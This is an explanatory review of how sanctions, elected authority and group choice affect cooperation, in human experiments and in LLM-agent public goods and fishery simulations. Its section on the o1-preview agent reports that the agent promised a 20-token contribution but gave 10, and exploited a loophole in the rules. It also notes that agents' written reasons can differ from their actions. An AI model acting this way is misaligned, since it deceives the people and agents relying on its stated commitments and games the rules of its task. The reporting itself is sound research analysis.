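# Sanctions, authority and voting as means of stabilising cooperation among AI agents

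## Social dilemmas, sanctions and how welfare is counted

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. The usual example is a shared lake, where each fisher gains from a bigger catch but the fish die out if everyone takes more. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how people get out of such situations, and in the last few years researchers have given the same problem to LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that receives a description of the state of a game or task in words, chooses an action and receives the result.

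Researchers are testing three old remedies on AI agents. A group can impose sanctions, which are penalties or rewards for what its members do. It can create an authority, a role that lets one member or an outside body set rules or impose sanctions on the rest. It can also vote. A typical experiment adds one of these remedies to a simple game and compares how the agents behave with and without it. Many of the games, and some of the exact numbers, come from earlier research with people.

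### Paying in and taking out

The public goods game is the plainest of these dilemmas. Each of $N$ players receives an endowment of $e$ tokens and decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many to put into a common pot; call player $i$'s contribution $c_i$. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor $\alpha$ and shares the result equally among all the players, whoever paid in. Player $i$ ends the round with

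$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

The first term is what the player kept, and the second is an equal share of the enlarged pot. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran this game with LLM agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, setting $e = 20$ and $\alpha = 1.6$. With these values and five players, each player earns 20 tokens if nobody contributes and 1.6 × 100 / 5 = 32 tokens if everybody contributes everything.

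A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. If the player puts it in the pot, it grows to 1.6 and is split equally among the five players, so each receives 0.32. The contributor loses 0.68, and the other four gain 1.28 between them. This holds whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about their own tokens should contribute nothing. A free rider (a member who takes the shared benefit and contributes little or nothing) earns 45.6 tokens among four full contributors, who get 25.6 each. A player who contributes everything while the other four contribute nothing ends up with 6.4. Any game with $\alpha$ above 1 and below $N$ has this structure.

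In theory, repeating the game does not help if everyone knows when it will end. In a ten-round game, nobody has a selfish reason to contribute in the tenth round, so contributing in the ninth cannot earn goodwill that would bring contributions in the tenth, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. In practice, people do contribute at first. In a survey of twelve such experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, average contributions started at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment, but by the final period 73 percent of the 1,042 participants were contributing nothing.

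In a common-pool resource game, the players start with a shared stock that regrows, and each decides how much to take. Players cooperate by limiting what they take. A group that takes too much destroys the stock for good, a danger that the public goods game lacks. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version for LLM agents, a simulation platform called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation).

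In its main scenario, a fishery, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, each agent privately decides how many tons to catch. The program carries out all five decisions at once and publishes them, and the agents then talk freely in ordinary language. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything more. A full run lasts twelve months.

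Piatti and colleagues define a sustainability threshold, the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. For a stock $h(t)$ and a growth factor $g$ it is

$$f(t) = \max\{x \mid g\,(h(t) - x) \ge h(t)\}$$

If the lake holds 100 tons and the remaining fish double each month, that comes to 50 tons, or 10 per agent. Even a small excess soon empties the lake. If all five agents take 12 tons instead of 10, the lake drops to 40 tons and regrows to 80. Taking another 60 leaves 20, which regrow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 are left. Each agent has then caught 32 tons in all, compared with the 120 that a year of restraint would have brought. Each agent is still tempted to take more, because an extra ton taken from a lake at its threshold leaves the group with 2 fewer tons a month later, and the agent who took it bears only a fifth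 of that loss.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in three scenarios with the same mathematics: the fishery, a sheep pasture and a polluted river. Of the 45 combinations of model and scenario, 43 ended in collapse. The two exceptions were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both in the fishery. Many of the weaker models emptied the lake in the first month, with each agent taking 20 tons. Removing the monthly discussion from the stronger models' runs raised overuse by 22 percent. Adding a sentence to the agents' memory, telling them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the threshold, lengthened survival by four months on average. The researchers call this universalization, after the moral question "what if everybody did that?"

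The 43 collapses occurred with models from 2023 and early 2024, and some newer models avoid collapse. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with three runs per model. Every model tested in both studies passed or failed as before, and a newer one, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sustained the fishery for all twelve months with 119.4 of a possible 120 tons per agent. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely replicated the original and found that models with reasoning-oriented training did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that some recent small models could sustain the resource too. Researchers still use the platform. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves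 During Collapse?* (2026), for example, sets its experiment in a GovSim commons.

Two of the reproduction's findings matter for anyone adding rules to such a game. First, the agents make their first catch before they can talk. Curvo and colleagues mainly attribute the collapses in months one and two to this, so an early collapse may reflect the order of the stages as much as the agents' willingness to cooperate. Second, nearly all the models that had failed with fish lasted the year when the fishery was rewritten as a shared house where agents must clear away accumulating rubbish. The underlying mathematics was the same in both versions, so the incentives cannot explain the difference.

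### Punishing a free rider

Peer punishment is a sanction that one ordinary group member pays to impose on another. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) established it in the literature with an experiment on 112 students in Zurich. The students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each member, a multiplier of 1.6. Each student played ten periods with a punishment stage and ten without.

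In the punishment stage, the players saw one another's contributions and could assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point removed 10 percent of the target's earnings for that period. The first point assigned to a target cost the punisher 1 token, and the price per point then rose, so ten points cost 30 tokens. A free rider among three full contributors earned 44 tokens, so each point removed 4.4. The screen listed the other players in a new random order every period to stop anyone from building a reputation or pursuing a grudge.

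If all the players are selfish, and know it of one another, the extra stage should change nothing. Punishing costs tokens and brings the punisher none back in that period, so nobody does it, and nobody need fear it. The students behaved quite differently:

| Groups | Mean contribution without punishment | Mean contribution with punishment | Final period, without | Final period, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
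| New members every period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the stable groups, 82.5 percent of players contributed their whole endowment in the last period with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the last period without it. The further someone's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more punishment points they received. In the stable groups, players who had contributed less than their whole endowment and were punished raised their contribution in the next period in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

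In an earlier working-paper version, Fehr and Gächter (1999) suggest that people paid to punish because they were angry. Free riding provoked strong negative emotions among the cooperators, and an angry person's threat to punish is credible even when carrying it out loses money. They also cite a theoretical result that a minority of fair-minded punishers can be enough to keep a whole group fully cooperating. This explanation does not automatically carry over to LLM agents. A punishment stage works on people because some of them will punish at a loss. LLM agents might do the same if they imitate human indignation, but might not if they only count tokens, so this has to be tested experimentally.

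### Who pays for the punishing

Punishing a free rider is itself a contribution to a public good, so others can free ride on it. Suppose that in the five-player game a punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. A player who withholds all 20 tokens saves 20 × 0.68 = 13.6, so five points, which take away 15, make withholding unprofitable. If the free rider then contributes fully in the next round, every other member gains 6.4. A member who paid the 5 tokens for all five points comes out 1.4 ahead, while a member who paid nothing comes out 6.4 ahead. Each of them benefits from the punishment but does better if someone else pays for it. Leaving the cost of punishing free riders to others is called second-order free riding.

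One could punish the non-punishers, but doing so also lowers the punisher's own payoff, and some will shirk it in turn. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) describes this regress and a second problem. Once punishment has succeeded and everyone contributes, nobody can tell which members would punish a free rider, since there is no one to punish. Punishers then have no evolutionary advantage, so their number drifts, and too few may be left to respond when a free rider next appears.

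*Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reviews the human evidence and lists several weaknesses of peer punishment in addition to second-order free riding. Punishment fails when it is too weak relative to what it costs the punisher. Free riders sometimes punish cooperators out of spite or revenge. A group can also punish so much that it ends up poorer, even though it sustains cooperation.

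An obvious answer is pool punishment, in which members pay in advance for a police force or sheriff to do the punishing. Payments to the fund can be checked even when no one is misbehaving, so the sheriff can also penalise second-order free riders, the members who do not pay. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, found that most participants chose this system over peer punishment when it also penalised second-order free riders, although they had to pay for it even when there was no one to punish. Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, tested a related scheme in which a leader punishes with money that the followers choose to give.

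Centralising the power to punish raises the question of who should hold it. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, object that the case for central punishment assumes a legitimate authority without explaining where it came from. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Strike one hundred to educate one*, peer punishment has on the whole worked better than central punishment. Central punishment works better when the group has elected the authority.

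Gross and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest evidence on this point. In their game, each of five members began with equal punishment power. Where members had to keep that power, contributions fell over twenty rounds. Where they could freely transfer it to one another, contributions rose slightly. A third set of groups had the same distributions of power imposed on them round by round, and their contributions declined much as in the groups with equal power. The confidence intervals for the contribution trends under voluntary and imposed transfers overlap, so that comparison alone is weak evidence, but earnings also grew significantly faster where transfers were voluntary. Cooperation still declined in 10 of the 27 groups with voluntary transfers, mostly those that failed to settle power on a member who had reliably punished free riders. An authority therefore seems to need both the members'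 consent and a suitable holder, and a vote is one way to look for both.

### One added rule

All of these arrangements can grow very elaborate, but most experiments with LLM agents add only one rule, role or stage, such as a punishment stage or a vote, to an otherwise unchanged game. We can call this a minimal institution. Keeping the endowment, multiplier, group size and agents' information the same lets researchers attribute a change in behaviour to the institution.

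Isolating the effect of punishment is harder than it sounds, and Fehr and Gächter's classic experiment did not fully do so. Players saw each member's contribution when punishment was possible but only the group's total when it was not, so the treatment added information as well as the power to punish. Fehr and Gächter knew this and ran two further sessions without punishment in which players saw every contribution. The extra information made no difference.

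LLM agents add a further complication because an institution reaches them as text. The rules of a punishment stage lengthen the prompt, mention free riding or fairness, and may contain a numerical instruction. In the GovSim fishery, Silverio et al. confirmed that the universalization sentence improves survival, but traced most of the gain to its numerical instruction rather than its moral principle. Researchers who add a rule and find more cooperation should therefore check whether the same words without the rule would have worked as well.

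### What a group has left

Suppose an institution does raise contributions. Whether the members are better off depends on what it cost them, and for the public goods game one can work this out exactly. Let each punishment point cost the punisher $k$ tokens and the target $f$ tokens, and let $p$ be the average number of points per player per round. Every point that one player assigns another receives, so the average player assigns $p$ and receives $p$, and loses $kp$ on the first count and $fp$ on the second. The pot returns $\alpha c$ to the average player, where $c$ is the mean contribution. Putting these together gives

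$$\text{mean payoff} = e + (\alpha - 1)\,c - (k + f)\,p$$

Net welfare per player is the group's total payoff, minus the cost of sanctions, divided by the number of members. The target's loss counts as a cost, however well deserved, because those tokens vanish from the group. With $e = 20$, $\alpha = 1.6$, $k = 1$ and $f = 3$, the mean payoff is $20 + 0.6c - 4p$, where $c$ is the mean contribution and $p$ is the number of sanction points per player. An institution that raises the mean contribution from 10 to 15 tokens adds 3 tokens per player but loses $4p$ to sanctions, so it raises net welfare only if $p$ stays below 0.75 per round.

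| Mean contribution | Punishment points per player | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 28 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 26 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 23 |

Contributions are the same in the last three rows. In a group of five, 0.75 points per player is 3.75 points in total, so one member who assigns four points every round cancels the whole gain. In general, the break-even rate is $(\alpha - 1)\,\Delta c / (k + f)$, where $\Delta c$ is the rise in the mean contribution. A sanctioning institution loses the least welfare when everybody believes the threat and hardly anyone has to carry it out.

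The formula changes when sanctions work differently. If a fine goes to the other members instead of disappearing, their gain offsets the target's loss, so $f$ drops out and the break-even rate in the example rises from 0.75 to 3. A reward that costs the giver 1 token and brings the receiver 1 cancels out. Any fixed cost of running the institution is subtracted from the total. Extra endowments can also make comparisons between games misleading. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add a separate allowance of 20 tokens for sanctioning, so universal free riding yields 40 tokens and full cooperation 52. The gap is still 12, but comparing that 40 with the 32 from full cooperation in the plain game would wrongly suggest that free riders do better than cooperators.

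The effect of punishment on welfare also depends on how long the groups play. In the Zurich experiment, punishment at first made the groups poorer, because players had to carry out their threats before anyone believed them. It left the stable groups better off from the fourth period onward, with a gain of about 20 percent by the end. In groups whose membership changed every period, the gain appeared only in the last two periods and reached about 10 percent. A three-period experiment would have found a loss in both kinds of group.

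*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how often punishment makes groups of people better off. It tested 7,100 participants in 360 versions of the game, arranged in matched pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. In the first and larger wave, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered average efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. Efficiency here measures earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody contributes everything. The effect varied widely. In some kinds of game efficiency fell from 0.78 to 0.44, and in others it rose from 0.56 to 0.80. In a second wave, with fewer games and more groups in each, punishment again raised contributions and its effect on efficiency varied similarly widely,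 though the average loss was smaller and statistically borderline.

The best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether the players could talk. The ratio of a punishment's impact to its cost, roughly $f/k$, had almost no predictive value. Both terms appear in the formula, but they only set the cost of each point, while $p$ and $c$ depend on how people react. (Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may also have picked up noise on this feature.) They also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to forecast the results of new games, and the academics' average forecast was scarcely better than guessing the overall mean every time. We are therefore unlikely to be able to judge an institution for LLM agents from its design alone, or from contributions alone, without counting what the members have left.

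For a common-pool game, the corresponding figure is the total catch minus any losses from sanctions. The headline measure, survival, can mislead here too, even without sanctions. In the reproduction by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o both sustained the lake for the full twelve months, a perfect survival score. But the GPT-4-turbo agents caught 120 tons each, while the GPT-4o agents caught only 71 because they fished far more cautiously than the lake required.

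## Letting agents choose a group that can punish

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the experimenters decided whether the players could punish one another. Outside a laboratory, people can often choose for themselves by joining one club, firm or treaty rather than another. A group that punishes free riders may cooperate well once it is running, but anyone who joins it risks being punished and may have to give something up to punish others. If most people stay away for those reasons, the group never gets started.

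Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this on people in an experiment published in 2006. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted it for LLM agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning*.

### What people did

The original experiment had 84 participants in groups of twelve, who played thirty rounds. In each round, players first chose between a sanctioning group and a sanction-free group. They then played a public goods game with those who had made the same choice. Each player had 20 tokens, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend these on rewards, which cost the giver 1 token and gave the receiver 1, or on punishments, which cost the giver 1 and took 3 from the target. Members of the sanction-free group kept theirs. Without sanctions, each player earned 40 tokens a round if everyone free rode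 and 52 if everyone cooperated fully.

*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports that only 36.9 percent of people joined the sanctioning group in the first round. Its members punished free riders so heavily that the group averaged 38.1 tokens each that round, against 44.4 in the sanction-free group. But contributions in the sanction-free group then collapsed, and from the fifth round onward a high contributor in the sanctioning group earned more than a free rider outside it. By the last round 92.9 percent had joined the sanctioning group, and they were contributing 19.4 of their 20 tokens.

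Of the players who moved into the sanctioning group, 27 percent switched from contributing nothing to contributing everything from one round to the next. Most newcomers (63 percent) also started punishing immediately, although a player who cared only about earning tokens would have left punishment to others.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford only 64 percent of participants were in the sanctioning group at the end, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the group's lead in earnings was too small to be statistically reliable. The early losses recurred in all seven laboratories, but the early reluctance to join did not, since more than half the participants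 in each laboratory joined in the first round.

People used 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. Each punishment token was associated with a 0.44-token rise in the next contribution, while rewards had no reliable effect. When Gürerk offered people a group that could only reward, cooperation started fairly high and then decayed. His explanation is that rewards go to those who already cooperate and must continue as long as the cooperation does, whereas a believable threat of punishment costs nothing while everyone complies.

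### The same choice for LLM agents

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the tokens, multiplier and prices, but cut the game to seven agents and fifteen rounds. All seven agents in a group ran on the same model and could not talk to one another. Each saw its own choices, stated reasons and payoffs from the previous five rounds, along with an anonymous record of what everyone had done. The program reshuffled the agents' identifying numbers every round, so no agent could track another through the game.

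The researchers compared four ordinary language models with three reasoning models, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They ran one of the reasoning models, o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They ran most configurations five times, but to save money they ran o1-preview (at $55 a run) and o3-mini at high effort only once each. The first four rows of the table are the ordinary models. An agent counts as free riding in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

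| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Joined sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.57 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
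| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.24 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. Whether agents joined the sanctioning group depended less clearly on the type of model. Agents running on o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort stayed out more than half the time, but those running on o3-mini at medium effort joined in every round of every run. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, stayed out 41 percent of the time, and none of them was ever a free rider. Agents in all nine configurations rewarded more than they punished, the reverse of what people did.

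The best ordinary models look about as cooperative as people, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude, but some of the human figures they use are not comparable with the models' figures. The human mean contribution of 18.3 tokens covers only members of the sanctioning group, and people outside it averaged 2.9. The 92.9 percent of people who joined that group is from the last of thirty rounds, while the models' figures average over all agents and all rounds. It is reasonable to compare the Llama agents' 18.7 tokens with the human 18.3, because those agents were almost always in the sanctioning group, but the same comparison is not reasonable for a model like GPT-4o-mini.

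Llama also joined the punishing group from the start, whereas people took many rounds to do so, possibly because its training text included accounts of such experiments. Gürerk found that people were less reluctant to join a punishing group once they had seen the results of an earlier session. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, did not tell their agents that the game would repeat because they were concerned about this kind of background knowledge.

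### Four patterns over fifteen rounds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models by how their behaviour changed during the game. The four ordinary models were "increasingly cooperative", meaning their contributions rose to a high level and stayed there. Only o1-mini was "increasingly defecting", with contributions that fell towards zero as its agents left the sanctioning group. At low and medium effort, o3-mini showed "no change", and its contributions stayed near 10 tokens. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were "unstable" and swung between cooperating and free riding. These are the two configurations with a single run, so the swings could be due to chance in one group rather than how the model usually behaves.

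One o1-mini agent's record shows how the slide into free riding began. In round 1 it joined the sanctioning group, hoping to encourage higher contributions, and gave 10 tokens. The other members punished it so heavily that it finished the round on −10.71. Without sanctions, a member who gives 10 tokens ends up with more than 30, so the sanctions had cost this agent over 40. It noted that the others had also contributed around 10, so they were probably not punishing a free rider. The agent then moved to the sanction-free group, where it contributed nothing and was still free riding in round 10. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment usually contributed more in the round after they were punished, but they had no other group to escape to.

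An o1-preview agent left the group in round 4 because it had noticed that free riders outside earned a steady 40 tokens, while its own earnings inside depended on how well the others cooperated. It later returned, and in round 9 it received 19 reward tokens and earned 66. Near the end of the game it announced that it would contribute 20 tokens but contributed 10.

The same agent found a loophole in the rules. An agent alone in the sanctioning group faces no social dilemma, because it gets the whole enlarged pot back. Contributing 20 tokens returns 32, and the agent earns 52 for the round whatever the others do. The human version avoids this by giving anyone alone in a group a fixed 40 tokens and no decision to make.

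The agents running on o3-mini at medium effort, which never left the sanctioning group, gained little from it. In the one group whose reasoning the researchers quote at length, the agents gave 10 tokens round after round, including the last, when a selfish player would have had nothing to lose by giving less. The quoted agent called the power to sanction a "safety net". Since everyone gave the same amount, it saw no reason to punish or reward anyone. It never tried using rewards to raise contributions above 10 tokens, although full contributions would have earned each member 6 more tokens per round. Membership of a sanctioning group is therefore a poor measure of cooperation on its own.

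### The reasons the agents gave

Each agent had to justify every decision in writing. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the justifications into fifteen types, and a justification could belong to several. Fostering cooperation appears as a reason in 91.5 percent of the cooperative models' justifications for their contributions and 28.1 percent of o1-mini's. Free riding appears in 0.1 percent of the cooperative models' justifications and 28.3 percent of o1-mini's.

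Self-interested reasoning seems common to the cooperative models and the defecting one, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues interpret the difference between them as prosocial thinking versus self-interested calculation. In their data, 94.5 percent of justifications for choosing a group contained economic reasoning, mostly about maximising payoffs, for both kinds of model. For contributions, the figure was 86.4 percent for the cooperative models and 92.0 percent for the defecting one. Their justifications differed mainly on what would raise earnings.

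A Llama agent that gave all its tokens, for instance, wanted to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Taken literally, this reasoning is wrong, because in a group of seven each token returns only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, to the agent that gives it. Giving raises the agent's own payoff only if it leads others to give more or to hand out rewards, a possibility the agent also mentioned. The o1-mini agents calculated the return correctly, but their groups earned less.

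Concerns about risk, complexity or retaliation appear in 55.5 percent of o1-mini's justifications for staying out of the sanctioning group, compared with 12.0 percent for the cooperative models. Free riding appears in 20.4 percent of o1-mini's justifications. These stated reasons may not reflect the actual ones, since an agent can write one thing and do another, as the o1-preview agent did when it promised 20 tokens and gave 10.

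### What the groups earned

The net-welfare formula shows how much of each group's gain from cooperating was lost to punishment. Whether it applies here depends on whether both groups received the extra 20 tokens. The main text of *Corrupted by Reasoning* mentions these tokens only for members of the sanctioning group. But a sample record in the appendix shows a member of the sanction-free group receiving them too, and the o1-preview agent could not otherwise have steadily earned 40 tokens while contributing nothing. Both groups therefore received the allowance, as in the original human experiment.

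Each pot returns 1.6 tokens to its members for every token they put in, however the agents divide themselves between the groups, and rewards cancel out. The formula therefore needs only the extra 20 tokens. With $c$ the mean contribution and $p$ the number of punishment tokens per agent per round, it becomes

$$\text{mean payoff} = 40 + 0.6\,c - 4p$$

Only the observed payoffs in the table below come from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The predictions come from putting their mean contributions into the formula with $p = 0$, and the last column is the amount of punishment that would explain the shortfall.

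| Model | Predicted without punishment | Observed | Shortfall | Implied punishment tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 48.07 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.6 | 45.71 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 46.83 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 45.6 | 43.71 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 45.5 | 43.49 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 46.6 | 41.47 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.9 | 41.40 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
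| o1-mini | 43.2 | 39.83 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 47.5 | 36.95 | 10.6 | 2.6 |

GPT-4o fits almost exactly, as expected, because its ratio of punishments to rewards rounds to zero. The other extreme is o3-mini at high effort. Its agents contributed 12.57 tokens on average, more than any other reasoning configuration, but earned 36.95, less than the 40 that seven agents would have earned if none had contributed anything.

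The members of the sanctioning group also probably bore the loss in that run. The agents were outside the group 29.5 percent of the time and free rode 29.5 percent of the time, so the free riders were probably the ones outside. If those outside contributed nothing and earned 40 tokens each, the members of the sanctioning group averaged less than 36. Something similar happened with people in their first round, but their sanctioning groups recovered within a few rounds.

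As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased across three settings, its contributions rose (9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens) and its earnings fell (43.7, 41.5 and 37.0). Ranking the settings by contributions alone would therefore reverse their order by earnings. This is the only comparison in the experiment that varies just the amount of reasoning, and the rise in contributions is contrary to what the title *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests. However, there was only one run at high effort, so the comparison is weak evidence for any conclusion.

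Llama has a milder version of the same problem. Its agents contributed 5 tokens more than GPT-4o's and earned about 1 token less. If punishment explains all of this shortfall, then at 0.06 punishments per reward each agent must also have given about 18 reward tokens per round, nearly its whole allowance. Rewards this large have occurred, since the o1-preview agent received 19 tokens in one round. Seven agents who reward one another on this scale end up where they started, minus what they lose to occasional punishment. GPT-4o-mini's agents lost far more, and since none of them ever free rode, the punishments must have fallen on agents who were contributing at least 6 tokens.

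The implied amounts are estimates, since tokens may have vanished in other ways, such as when agents assigned them to members who did not exist. The published averages are also slightly inconsistent. Dividing o3-mini's total earnings at medium effort by fifteen rounds gives 42.9 tokens per round, not the published 41.5. Gaps of a token or two therefore mean little, and Llama's earnings varied enough between runs that it might overtake GPT-4o in a repeat. The shortfalls of 7.5 and 10.6 tokens are too large to explain this way.

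### Whether reasoning is to blame

Apart from the effort settings of o3-mini, the experiment compares models that differ in much more than reasoning, such as size, training data and developer. Li and Shirado made a closer comparison by testing a version with explicit reasoning and one without it in each of four model families. In their public goods game, each member of a group of four decided once whether to contribute 100 points or keep them, and contributions were doubled.

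| Family | Contributed, without reasoning | Contributed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini-2.0-Flash, Flash-Thinking) | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude-3.7-Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 99% | 93% |

Cooperation fell in every model family, although barely in Anthropic's. Making GPT-4o write out fifteen steps of reasoning first also lowered its rate of contributing, from 96 percent to 33 percent. This is much better evidence that reasoning can lower cooperation than a comparison between Llama and o1-mini.

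Reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models punished. Li and Shirado also told models that one participant had taken points from another, and let them spend points to penalise the taker. GPT-4o did so 98 percent of the time, and the reasoning model o1 did so 59 percent of the time. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its non-reasoning model, 100 percent of the time compared with 95 percent.

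DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 percent of these one-off games, yet in the repeated game with a sanctioning group it gave 14.34 tokens out of 20 and never free rode. Repetition, the sanctions, the option of giving part of the endowment or the wording of the prompt could each explain the difference. The division between ordinary and reasoning models may already be out of date. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their simulations between January and March 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

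### What the agents were never asked to face

The prompt gave the agents no goal, but it included the instruction to "reason deeply about the best strategy" and showed their running total. The sample history in the appendix also includes the agent's rank. Agents had to work out whether "best" meant best for themselves or for the group, so some of the difference between models may come from how they interpreted the instructions. When the researchers recast the game as a community project with identical incentives, free riding among o1-mini agents fell from 69 to 46 percent. That is a large change given that only the description differed, but it comes from one run.

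Each agent was also grouped only with agents that ran on the same model. A Llama agent, for example, shared its group with six other Llama agents that were inclined to do what it did. Nobody in the Llama groups free rode, so the experiment doesn't show whether Llama agents would have punished a determined free rider or just kept giving rewards.

Li and Shirado did mix models, in a ten-round game without sanctions. In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 agents, the GPT-4o agents began by cooperating 95 percent of the time, but the group's overall cooperation rate ended below 50 percent. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners in mixed groups, but all-GPT-4o groups earned over five times as much as all-o1 groups. A power to punish might protect the cooperators in a mixed group, but neither experiment tested this. The agents also could not talk to each other. Alsobay and colleagues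 found that, among people, the opportunity to talk was the best predictor of whether punishment would leave a group better off.

The most serious gap is that every run included a sanctioning group, so we cannot tell how much the same models would have contributed without one. The closest test is a single run in which a punishment token took 1 token from its target rather than 3. The Llama agents contributed 18.80 tokens on average in that run, compared with 18.71 before. Weakening the punishment by two thirds made no visible difference, and the agents might have contributed just as much with no threat of punishment.

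## Adding a punishment stage to games first run with people

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, has the same models play a public goods game with and without a punishment stage, a comparison missing from the group-choice experiment. No agent could opt out of the stage. The rules come from an experiment with people, in which punishment raised contributions in the last round by about twelve tokens. Among the agents, punishment lowered contributions by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens.

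### Level-k reasoning

Teo mainly asks whether language models reason about other players the way people do, and reports the punishment results in an appendix. Teo uses level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is level 1 and does the same, and so on.

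The usual illustration is a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. Repeating this reasoning endlessly leads to 0, the only number players would pick if everyone were perfectly rational and knew it. People's guesses average about 37, because most people stop after a step or two.

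Teo concludes that LLM agents are "static" level-k players, whose level depends on model size and the type of game but does not change during the game. The evidence from the guessing game is mixed. Guesses fell with model size for four of the six sizes tested, but the largest model picked 44.44 at every setting. That is 100 × (2/3)², so the model may have taken two steps down from 100. If the steps are counted from 50, it did not complete even one, because one step would give 33.33.

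Level-k theory is harder to apply to the public goods game, where a selfish player's best response is to contribute nothing, no matter what the others do. Teo instead measures how closely agents match a stated average contribution. The largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token the others gave, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who match others.

The main evidence for static play is that contributions without punishment fell by 0.91 tokens a round among people but rose slightly on average at every model size. This doesn't prove that the agents ignore what happens, however. If each agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 of the others' average contribution in the last round, a group of identical agents settles at 10 tokens each, even though every agent responds to the others in every round.

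### The same game with and without punishment

The models were six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Using one model family prevents differences between developers from affecting the comparison, but even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

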